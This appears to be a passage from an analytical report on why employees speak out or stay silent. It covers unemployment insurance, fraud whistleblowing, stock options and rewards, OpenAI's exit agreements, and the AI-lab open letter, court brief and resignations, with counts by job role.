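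In their 2022 draft, Dahl and Knepper estimate that workers withheld 307 charges because of the cut, or 28% of those they would otherwise have filed. They call this conservative because they assume that none of the missing charges had merit. But a net fall of 28% is well outside the range above. If workers did withhold that many charges, others must have filed enough new ones to replace most of them.

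Dahl and Knepper argue that employers let harassment get worse when they know workers are less willing to report it. Some of the additional harassment is serious enough that workers report it despite their higher threshold, which keeps the number of charges up and makes them stronger. They acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the increase in merit comes from workers' silence and how much from worse behavior by firms. In their model, both follow from greater reluctance to report, and Grittner and Johnson's findings make it credible that employers would respond this way. However, harassers might also become bolder because victims can't afford to quit, which would strengthen the charges even if workers were as willing to report as before.

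Internet searches support the idea that much harassment goes unreported. In the 2022 draft, national Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose and fell with unemployment, while the number of charges barely moved. Victims can search without their employer knowing, but managers, students and lawyers can also search for the phrase, so the searches are only a rough guide to how much harassment occurs.

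Together, the two studies provide better evidence that the cost of losing a job affects who complains than any survey of employees' fears does. They are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Savings and rival offers

Both studies concern complaints to a regulator, often by people to whom a few hundred dollars a week matters a lot. Sexual harassment complainants, for example, are overrepresented in retail, hotels and restaurants. The expected-loss formula helps show what might carry over to highly paid specialists. This table uses North Carolina's two benefit levels. The other figures are invented, and each person has a 50% chance of losing her job if she speaks.

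| Employee | Weekly pay | Chance of a new job | Weekly pay in new job | Expected weekly loss, $535 benefit | Expected weekly loss, $350 benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | $1,100 | 50% | $1,000 | $166 | $213 |
| Engineer with few prospects | $8,000 | 50% | $7,000 | $2,116 | $2,163 |
| Engineer with rival offers | $8,000 | 95% | $7,800 | $282 | $286 |

The benefit cut raises the technician's expected loss by 28% and the engineers' by about 2%, so unemployment benefits should have almost no effect on what the engineers do. Rival offers matter far more. With the higher benefit, the engineer with few prospects stands to lose 26% of her pay, compared with 15% for the technician, because the state caps the benefit. The engineer with rival offers stands to lose less than 4%. High pay alone therefore increases the loss an employee risks by speaking, and that loss is small only if another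 employer would pay about as much.

There is limited evidence that the result extends to better-paid workers. Dahl and Knepper split industries at the median wage and estimated that the effect of unemployment on merit was 0.40% per percentage point in the lower-paid half and 0.55% in the higher-paid half. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, and an industry just above the median pays far less than a leading technology company.

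Savings don't appear in the formula because they don't change how much income a person loses. But they should make the loss easier to bear, much as unemployment benefits do, since someone with two years' expenses in the bank can wait for a suitable job. They also remain available whatever a future employer thinks of her.

A rival offer is less secure, because other companies may lose interest in an engineer who criticizes her employer in public. In *Employment Harm from Disclosure of Investigations of Workplace Misconduct and Sexual Harassment*, Hersch and Viscusi (2026) ran an experiment on a large, nationally representative sample. Participants were considerably opposed to calling back job applicants who had been investigated for misconduct, even when the investigation had found none. Whistleblowers are in a different position from people accused of misconduct, but employers may be just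 as wary of someone associated with a dispute. Speaking out could also improve the engineer's chances if a rival admires her for it, so it matters who else is hiring in her field.

Job offers from rivals also make it easier to leave without saying anything. Unemployment benefits generally go to people who lose their jobs, not to those who simply quit, so higher benefits make it safer to stay and complain but do little for someone who wants to resign quietly. A rival offer makes both complaining and leaving easier (Hirschman's "voice" and "exit"), and an engineer who dislikes what her company is doing may take the offer and never say why. Better outside options could therefore increase resignations much more than public criticism.

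People with savings or a new job still face legal risk if they speak. Many employers use non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which can restrict what people say even after they leave. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) describes a study of Glassdoor, where employees review their employers. After California, New Jersey and Illinois prohibited agreements that conceal illegal conduct at work, mentions of harassment in reviews rose by 24%, and reviewers became less likely to hide details of their identity. These reviews are closer to public dissent than complaints to a regulator are, and some come from former employees, who no longer had that job to lose.

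## Corporate fraud: stock options, rewards and the price of speaking

Unemployment benefits change the cost of losing a job by a few hundred dollars a week at most. Much larger sums can encourage employees to report corporate fraud or discourage them from doing so. US law pays some whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, while many companies give their staff stock options that lose value if a fraud comes to light.

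Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. They started with shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. The cases settled before any verdict, so the frauds remain allegations. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the Enron whistleblower.

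In 64 cases, the company's own managers or board revealed the problem. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% |
| External auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
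| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Shareholders, law firms, clients and competitors | 17 | 11.2% |

Employees exposed more of these frauds than any other group, but still only about one in six, or 12% of all 216. Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so Dyck and colleagues credited them with a case if bets against the company had risen unusually before the news. Without that adjustment, the employees' share is 18.3%. It could be higher still, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The researchers also think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. If so, an uncounted number of people inside most of these companies knew and kept quiet.

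### Where the law pays whistleblowers

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in industries that do a lot of business with the government, such as healthcare. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%), an odds ratio of 4.3.

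A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005), but it is based on few cases. Other people exposed ten of the healthcare frauds. If employees had accounted for 14% of the total there too, they would have exposed one or two in addition to those ten, so the effect amounts to about five frauds. Some healthcare employees also had other motives. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, filed no lawsuit that could have earned him a reward. Dyck and colleagues think he may have wanted to limit his legal liability. He received a 27-month sentence.

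The researchers also tested other explanations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud, so the regulation of healthcare doesn't seem to explain the result. Companies with fewer layers of management did have more employee whistleblowers, but the healthcare result held after allowing for this. To check whether rewards encourage baseless claims, the researchers compared the share of lawsuits that were frivolous, which was lower in healthcare (37%) than elsewhere (58%). This test is weak because the lawsuits were filed by shareholders, who don't receive the rewards.

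Access to information makes fraud easier to discover, while a reward makes reporting it more worthwhile. A clerk in a hospital's billing department may learn about false invoices through her normal work, so a reward only has to make up for what she risks by reporting them. A short seller risks less by speaking but has to spend time and money looking for the fraud. Most employees outside healthcare have access to information about fraud but no reward for reporting it.

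Dyck and colleagues use a model to compare ten kinds of people who might expose a fraud. They estimate that a direct financial incentive raises the chance that a given kind does so by 23 percentage points, while a lack of inside information lowers it by 15 points. When they give more weight to larger frauds, the effect of money remains but the effect of inside information is no longer distinguishable from zero, perhaps because a large fraud is worth the effort of searching for it. The model treats the two effects as separate, so it doesn't test whether money matters more to people who already have the information.

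The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against dismissal for employees who report accounting problems, without offering them payment. The share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, but this is poor evidence that protection alone doesn't work. External auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which necessarily reduced everyone else's. Among the frauds that auditors didn't expose, the employees' share fell only from 20% to 17%, and the later figure rests on just five employee cases.

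### Stock options and silence

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Suppose she has options on 1,000 shares at $40 each and the shares now trade at $50. She could make $10,000 by using the options and selling the shares. If the price fell by 20%, to $40, she would make nothing. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices dropped by that much, on average, in the two days around a fraud's exposure.

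Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, argue that companies use stock options to discourage employees from reporting fraud. They analyzed 784 shareholder lawsuits that accused 663 companies of misreporting their finances between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with a control group that faced no such accusation, drawn from a database of executive pay, according to Columbia Business School (2016).

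Posner (2016) reports that while the accused companies were misreporting, they granted rank-and-file employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Among the accused companies, those with an employee whistleblower had granted an average of 1.37%, compared with 2.44% at those without one. Employees already held options on an average of 3.47% of shares at companies with a whistleblower, compared with 6.14% at those without one. Only about 10% of the accused companies had a whistleblower, according to *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017).

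In a discussion in the same journal issue, Sloan (2016) calls this evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Call and colleagues also describe it as "circumstantial", because they couldn't observe why employees spoke or kept quiet.

### What else could make these companies quieter

Before the alleged misreporting began, the accused companies were already granting options on 2.17% of their shares, 0.55 points above the control companies' average. The gap during the misreporting was 0.87 points, so nearly two-thirds of it may reflect pre-existing differences between the two groups. Grants fell to 1.67% after the misreporting came to light, which fits the idea of paying for silence. But options are also less attractive to employees once a scandal has lowered the share price, so a company might switch to other forms of pay.

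Differences between industries could explain the gap in whistleblowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 hospital companies and 100 software companies commit fraud. The hospital companies grant options on 1% of their shares, and 20 of them have a whistleblower because the False Claims Act offers a reward. The software companies grant options on 3%, and only 5 have a whistleblower because there is no reward. On average, companies with a whistleblower granted options on 1.4% of their shares and the others on 2.1%, even though the options didn't affect whether anyone spoke up. Comparing companies within the same industry would solve this problem, but companies in the same industry can still differ in other ways that affect both how many options they grant and whether employees stay silent.

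One such difference is optimism. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, cites research by Bergman and Jenter suggesting that companies pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the company's value. Optimistic employees might also be slower to suspect fraud, so their silence could mean they hadn't noticed it.

Other employees may keep quiet because they took part in the fraud. A team that books sales too early to keep the share price up gains from its options, but it also has to fear prosecution. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Armstrong, Kepler, Larcker and Shi argue that manipulating accounts depends on rank-and-file employees and their financial incentives, as well as on their bosses. In such cases, options would still lead to silence, but they would do so by first giving employees a reason to take part.

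The sums are also fairly small for most employees. At a company worth $5 billion with 10,000 employees, the difference in option holdings between quiet companies and those with a whistleblower, 2.67% of shares, would cover about $13,400 of shares per employee. A 20% fall in the share price would cost each of them at most $2,700. That seems too little to silence someone who would otherwise risk her job, though finance staff and managers may hold far more than the average.

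In an experiment, Scheetz and colleagues asked 211 people whether they would report a fraud, varying whether their stock options would soon vest (become available to use) and whether the options were currently worth anything. Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if options discouraged reporting. One reason may be that they planned to sell before reporting. Half of the employees who held options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud, which could be illegal insider trading.

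*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers paid in restricted stock, which they couldn't sell freely, with managers paid in unrestricted stock. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report when large rewards were available, but could make whistleblowing systems less effective without such rewards. Both experiments asked about imagined cases. They suggest that the effect of equity depends on when an employee can sell it. Call and colleagues couldn't examine this because they had no data on vesting.

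### Larger rewards

There is better evidence that rewards encourage reporting. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits that whistleblowers filed between 1994 and 2012. During this period, decisions by three appeals courts increased what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to earn. One decision, in 2002, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. Using the same difference-in-differences method as the unemployment insurance studies, the researchers found that lawsuits rose by 6.9% in the affected courts.

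The additional lawsuits don't seem to have been weaker. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that settled rose slightly. Whistleblowers were also no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first, though critics of rewards had feared they would be. The evidence on internal reporting is indirect, because employees who resolved a problem internally never filed a lawsuit.

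A small reward for reporting fraud may be worse than none. In an experiment described by NC State (2015), people who had already been offered money became more likely to report a fraud when the amount increased, but people who had no initial offer did not. One of the researchers thinks the first offer turned reporting into an economic decision, so employees may stay silent if they think the amount is too low.

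*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested whether money displaces other motives. In a laboratory, participants formed small firms in which a manager could break the law to benefit the firm at the expense of other participants, who played the public. An employee could report the manager, and in some versions the public could respond with a smiling or frowning face. According to the paper's 2017 draft, rewards made employees more likely to report and did not substantially weaken the influence of public approval or disapproval.

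### What whistleblowers lost

Dey and colleagues also traced what happened to up to 1,168 of the employees who sued. Court filings describe how employers treated the 897 who had first reported internally. According to these employees, 37% were fired and another 7% quit. Some 16% said they were harassed, and about 20% said the company did not retaliate. Only 6% of the companies opened an internal investigation. The filings give only one side of a legal dispute and, like the court cases on tenure, leave out most complaints that ended well.

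Retaliation looks even more common in the larger scandals that Dyck and colleagues studied. Of 17 named employees, 14 (82%) said their company had fired them, pushed them out or substantially changed their responsibilities.

To study longer-term effects, Dey and colleagues found the online career profiles of 89 whistleblowers from publicly traded companies. The whistleblowers had an average gap of 1.1 years before their next job. That job was equivalent to or better than the old one for 52% of them and worse for 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and most of the remaining profiles gave too little information to judge. About a third of the whistleblowers changed industry. These figures may be too favorable, because people whose careers have collapsed are probably less likely to keep a public profile.

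The researchers then matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. In the years after the lawsuit, the median income in the whistleblowers' neighborhoods was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The study used this figure in place of each person's own earnings, so a whistleblower who lost half her pay and stayed in the same house would show no loss, while one who moved to a cheaper city for an equally good job would appear poorer. The whistleblowers were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce, go bankrupt or commit traffic violations.

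*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a short summary by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos of their findings, says that most of the costs fell on rank-and-file employees and that middle and senior managers did not appear to suffer substantial costs. Their full paper also finds income losses among middle managers. The evidence on senior managers is thin and contradictory. They lived in richer neighborhoods five years later, but none of the six whose careers the researchers traced found an equivalent or better next job.

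Rank-and-file employees also filed most of the lawsuits (59%), while middle managers filed 27% and senior managers 4%. By contrast, most of the insiders among Beri and Baker's famous whistleblowers were mid-level or above. The two groups reported different kinds of wrongdoing, and seniority may also have helped the famous whistleblowers get noticed.

The researchers estimate that the average whistleblower could expect a reward of $140,000. They multiply the chance of a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's typical share (20%). That would cover ten years of the estimated income loss, at $6,500 a year, plus one year without work for someone who earned $75,000. But on these figures, fewer than one in five whistleblowers receive a reward, averaging about $760,000, and the rest receive nothing. The money also takes four years to arrive on average,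 so an employee without savings may be unable to wait.

### Now, later or never

These rewards apply only to certain violations, such as defrauding the government. An employee who wants to criticize a lawful decision can't expect one, but she may still have equity to lose, such as unvested shares or options, which her employer has promised her if she stays until a certain date.

Suppose an engineer has $400,000 in shares that vest in a year ($U$) and $200,000 in vested shares that she can't sell yet ($H$). She thinks there is a 50% chance ($p$) that the company will fire her before the year is over if she speaks now. Her criticism would reduce the share price by 5% ($d$) and her future earnings by $70,000 ($J$), whenever she made it. Speaking now is worth $250,000 to her ($M$), meaning that she would give up that much to do it. If she waits a year and then leaves, it is worth only 80% as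 much ($k$), because the company will have gone further with its plans. All these figures are invented. Her net gains, compared with silence, are

$$\text{speak now} = M - pU - d\,[(1-p)U + H] - J$$

$$\text{speak after leaving} = kM - d\,(U + H) - J$$

The table shows the results for these figures and for three variations, each of which changes one figure.

| Situation | Speak now | Speak after leaving | Stay silent |
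|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | −$40,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Only $50,000 unvested | $144,000 | $118,000 | $0 |
| Waiting removes 80% of the value of speaking | −$40,000 | −$50,000 | $0 |
| Share price would fall by 30% | −$140,000 | −$50,000 | $0 |

With the original figures, she waits for her shares to vest, leaves and then speaks. Subtracting the second formula from the first shows why:

$$\text{now} - \text{later} = (1-k)M - p(1-d)U$$

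Her future earnings and vested shares don't affect when she speaks, because she puts them at risk whenever she does. She waits because the value she loses by waiting ($50,000) is less than the unvested equity she can expect to lose by speaking now ($190,000). She would speak immediately if she had less than about $105,000 unvested.

Unvested equity therefore mainly affects when she speaks, but if the problem is urgent, she may never speak. In the third row, her criticism would be worth little after a year, so she says nothing, whereas she would have spoken at once if she had no unvested equity. A company that grants new equity every year can also keep her waiting, because she always has some unvested equity to lose by leaving.

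The share price and her future earnings matter more for whether she speaks at all. Selling her vested shares first would protect her from a fall in the price, but it could be illegal if she knows about a fraud. Employees of private companies also often can't sell when they want to. She would have more to lose by speaking after she leaves if an exit agreement put her vested shares at risk, as agreements at OpenAI once did.

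## The 2024 open letter and the 2025 court brief, counted by job

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from that month on the forum LessWrong, dates the practice to at least 2017 and quotes the terms. Signers agreed not to make disparaging statements that could harm the company's reputation, and to keep the agreement secret for the rest of their lives. If they broke it, they became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

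The risk of losing equity made the agreement hard to refuse. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whose report the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, found that employees who declined to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all the equity they had already earned. That equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

A clause like this could change the decision of the engineer in the last example, who came out $100,000 ahead by waiting for her shares to vest, leaving and then speaking. By then she would hold $600,000 in vested shares, or $570,000 after her criticism lowered the price. If the company has a chance $r$ of taking them back, she breaks even when

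$$100{,}000 - 570{,}000\,r = 0$$

which gives $r = 0.175$. If she thinks the chance is higher than about 18%, she stays silent, even though she no longer has a job to lose.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement when he left in April 2024, although his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He is the only former employee identified in the LessWrong post as having received the agreement and refused it. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were also not bound by it, either because they refused to sign or because OpenAI never gave it to them.

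After Piper's report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that such mutual agreements covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had once worked at OpenAI. She was confident that most other people had been able to get out of their promises, because many former employees had told her so and none had said otherwise.

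More than 500 people may have signed, by the post's estimate, but only five had publicly said they were released. One former employee said his release let him criticize OpenAI but didn't lift the clause that kept the agreement secret, so he asked the company for permission before mentioning it. Another, who had moved to the AI evaluation organization METR, couldn't recall ever worrying about financial penalties. This person thought criticism was discouraged more by ordinary confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over people's colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts.

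OpenAI's change removed none of those obstacles. The silence that followed suggests that the exit agreements were only one reason former employees hadn't spoken out, though many may have had no criticism to make. The change may have mattered to some, such as Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed an open letter in June, shortly after being released from his agreement.

### What the letter asked for

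Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. They argued that AI companies know much more than the public about the risks of their systems and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They wrote that employees could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They added that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

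The 2024 open letter asked AI companies for four commitments. First, they would stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other benefits. Second, they would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Third, they would let employees raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Fourth, they would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

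The letter disclosed very little, so it fits the definition of public dissent better than that of whistleblowing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found only one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from an AI safety center at Northwestern University, criticized the signatories for writing about non-disclosure agreements instead of the dangers of AI.

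The table shows who signed.

| Signatories' employer and status | By name | Anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Four of the five current employees withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former ones. This is consistent with people being more cautious when they have a job to lose, but with so few people, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google DeepMind. The former DeepMind employee, Ramana Kumar, had worked on AI safety there.

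### The court brief

Ten months later, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to consider their friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Such briefs let people who are not parties to a case offer the judge information or arguments. Musk accused OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped establish. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes the former employees' central claim, that OpenAI would "fundamentally violate its mission" if its nonprofit gave up control of the company.

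The brief was more confrontational than the letter. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) describes a declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Markov called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his involvement in the exit agreements. OpenAI did not respond directly to that accusation, but said that its nonprofit would remain and that it was adopting the same corporate structure as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked.

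Markov told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. He therefore had a financial reason to stay silent, although he worked at a rival and did not depend on OpenAI for a salary. An advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

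### Thirteen former employees

Seven people signed the letter by name and 12 signed the brief. Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed both, so the two documents have 15 named signatories, 13 of whom had worked at OpenAI. The letter's six anonymous signatories may include some of these 15, because some people who signed the brief still worked at OpenAI in June 2024 and may have signed the letter anonymously. The total number of people is therefore between 15 and 21.

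Neither the letter nor news reports of the brief give a full list of jobs. The next table draws on press coverage, the signatories' farewell posts and research papers, and the dates in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), another open letter that several of them signed. Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. "Borderline" marks machine learning researchers and engineers who worked on safety but could also count as technical staff.

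| Former employee | Signed | At OpenAI | Last area of work | Safety or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | Brief | 2020–2024 | Safety research | Clear |
| Rosemary Campbell | Brief | 2021–2024 | Policy research | Clear |
| Neil Chowdhury | Brief | Until 2024 | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Borderline |
| Jacob Hilton | Both | 2018–2023 | Alignment research | Borderline |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Both | 2022–2024 | Governance research | Clear |
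| Gretchen Krueger | Brief | 2019–2024 | Policy research | Clear |
| Todor Markov | Brief | Until 2024 | Safety-related research | Borderline |
| Richard Ngo | Brief | 2021–2024 | Governance research | Clear |
| Girish Sastry | Brief | 2019–2024 | Policy research | Clear |
| William Saunders | Both | 2021–2024 | Alignment research | Borderline |
| Carroll Wainwright | Both | Until 2024 | Alignment research | Borderline |
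| Jeffrey Wu | Brief | Until 2024 | Alignment research | Borderline |
| Daniel Ziegler | Letter | 2018–2021 | Engineering for research on human feedback | Borderline |

Six of the 13 are clear cases and seven are borderline. None of them worked in product or infrastructure engineering in their last job. SQ Magazine, a statistics site, puts engineers at about a third of OpenAI's staff, so 13 people picked at random would include about four engineers.

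Journalists also describe these jobs differently. Goldman writes that most of the people behind the brief had titles related to AI safety, alignment and policy. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) calls Adler a safety researcher. But Bloomberg Law describes the same 12 people as "data scientists and technicians". Both descriptions can be accurate, because an alignment researcher may spend her day writing code and training models. Hilton, Wainwright and Wu helped write OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. That research was meant to make models behave as people want, but it also led to ChatGPT.

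Eight of the nine signatories whose starting year appears in the table had joined by 2021, when OpenAI had about 300 employees by SQ Magazine's count. It had 770 in 2023, so at least 61% of the staff that year had joined after 2021. Dworkin and Baucus found the opposite pattern in court cases, where external whistleblowers had shorter tenures than internal ones. OpenAI's early employees had joined a much smaller organization with a stronger nonprofit identity, so they may have felt more strongly about its change of direction, and they had also had more time to leave.

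### How over-represented safety staff are

Calculating a representation ratio (a group's share of the speakers divided by its share of the staff) requires the number of people who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI in 2024. The available estimates are rough. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work. That figure excludes many people who worked on the safety of existing models. At the Musk trial in May 2026, the OpenAI board member Zico Kolter described a wider set of teams, including those that write rules for models' behavior and investigate misuse. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a news update from the trial, puts the total across these teams at about 200.

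The size of the whole staff is also uncertain. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* estimates that OpenAI had 3,946 employees in the second quarter of 2024. That may be too high, because Revelio's figure of 3,124 for the end of 2023 is about four times the 770 that SQ Magazine reports for that year.

The lowest estimate of the safety share is 0.8%, which divides the smallest safety staff (30) by the largest total (3,946). The highest is 26% (200 of 770), which is almost certainly too high because it divides a safety staff from 2026 by a total from 2023, before OpenAI grew several times larger. Kolter's 200 people would make up only 2% of Revelio's 2026 estimate of 10,021 employees. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, likewise concludes that AI companies' investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" next to their spending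 on more powerful systems.

The table shows the ratio for both extremes and for 30 out of 770, or 3.9%.

| Who counts as safety or policy staff | Share of the 13 | Ratio if 0.8% of staff | Ratio if 3.9% of staff | Ratio if 26% of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 100% | 132 | 26 | 3.9 |
| All except Markov, Wu and Ziegler | 77% | 101 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Only the six clear cases | 46% | 61 | 12 | 1.8 |

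The second row leaves out the three people who could best be described as ordinary technical staff. Ziegler was a machine learning engineer, Goldman's 2025 article describes Markov only as a researcher, and Wu had co-written the paper on GPT-2, one of OpenAI's early language models. Counting them as ordinary technical staff lowers the ratio by less than a quarter. The uncertainty about OpenAI's staff changes the ratio far more, by a factor of 34.

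The smallest figure, 1.8, also exaggerates the effect of recoding, because it recodes only the signatories. If alignment researchers count as technical staff among the signatories, they should count as technical staff in the rest of the company too. If half of Kolter's 200 people do similar technical work, the safety and policy share falls from 26% to 13%, and the ratio for the six clear cases rises from 1.8 to 3.6. Safety and policy staff are over-represented on any reasonable count. If their true share was between 4% and 10%, the ratio for all 13 is between 10 and about 25.

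But all 13 had left OpenAI, so it would be better to compare them with other former employees. Kokotajlo said that about 14 of the 30 people working on long-term safety had left by August 2024. If safety staff quit at a higher rate than their colleagues, they would be over-represented among critics even if every former employee were equally willing to speak. For example, if safety staff made up 4% of all employees but 20% of those who left, the ratio for all 13 would fall from 25 to 5.

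### A shared network

The ratio also counts each signature as a separate decision, even though these people knew one another. Kokotajlo helped organize the 2024 letter. That August, he and Saunders wrote to a California state senator to criticize OpenAI's opposition to an AI safety bill. Less than two weeks after the brief, as Fortune reported, another group published *Not for Private Gain*, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry signed it along with five other former OpenAI employees. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had filed the brief, also signed it.

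Across the three documents, 18 former OpenAI employees gave their names. Six of them had worked on at least one of two OpenAI papers about training language models with human feedback. Ziegler, Wu and Nisan Stiennon helped write the first, in 2019, and Wu, Hilton, Wainwright and Ryan Lowe helped write the second, in 2022.

Shared ties like these make the 13 signatures weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose safety and policy staff made up 26% of the people who might have signed, the highest estimate above. If 13 people from this pool had each decided independently to sign, the chance that all of them worked in safety or policy would be $0.26^{13}$, or about one in 40 million. If only three had decided independently and the other ten had followed friends, the chance would rise to $0.26^3$, or nearly 2%.

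Friends can influence each other's decisions directly. In the Palermo experiment, far more students refused an unethical request when two other people in the room refused first. A former safety researcher whose old teammates have already signed a letter knows she won't be the only target if the company responds, while a former infrastructure engineer may not know anyone who has signed.

She may also never have been asked to sign. Organizers need people they can trust to keep a draft secret, so they are likely to start with former colleagues. Suppose they ask 48 people from safety and policy and 4 from other teams, and a quarter of each group agrees. The letter would have 12 signatures from safety and policy and 1 from other teams, even though both groups were equally willing to sign. To measure willingness, researchers would need a list of everyone the organizers approached, including those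 who said no.

### The subject of the letter

Both documents were also about subjects that especially matter to people in safety and policy. The 2024 letter concerned the right to speak about risks, including inequality and misinformation as well as human extinction. An engineer who objected to their employer's use of copyrighted books, or to its working hours, would have had less reason to sign. The 2025 brief defended the nonprofit mission that had first drawn its signatories to OpenAI.

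Platformer describes a pattern in which technology companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards and later cut back their teams when commercial pressure grows. Some of these employees then speak out. This would explain why safety staff dominate even if they are no braver than engineers, because their work lost priority, while engineers on growing product teams had no similar grievance. Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 that people focused on long-term safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

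OpenAI's staff had already signed a protest on another subject in November 2023, when the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned after the board dismissed him. If nearly everyone signs, every large group's representation ratio must be close to 1, so engineers must have signed in large numbers. They challenged the board that controlled their employer while they still worked there.

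That protest carried much less personal risk than the later ones. Employees were joining a majority, and they wanted to bring back a chief executive who would be grateful for their support. As Platformer notes, they also had a financial reason to sign, because the company's commercial prospects under Altman meant their equity could be worth millions of dollars. Markov and the others who signed the brief would have made their own equity worth less if they had succeeded.

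## The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Groups signed the 2024 open letter and the 2025 court brief, which makes it hard to tell who decided independently to speak and who followed a friend. In 2026, several employees individually criticized their labs in resignation letters and press essays as they left. Three others wrote a joint letter after OpenAI fired them. The table lists seven people whose departures received wide coverage.

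| Person | Lab and job | Time at the lab | How they left | Main public complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of Safeguards Research | Years | Resigned, February | The world is in peril, and not only from AI |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research scientist | About 2 years | Resigned, February | OpenAI's advertising strategy |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher | 4 months | Resigned, September | Labs are racing toward superintelligence |
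| David Robinson | OpenAI, head of safety transparency work | 3.5 years | Resigned, October | OpenAI relies on trial and error |
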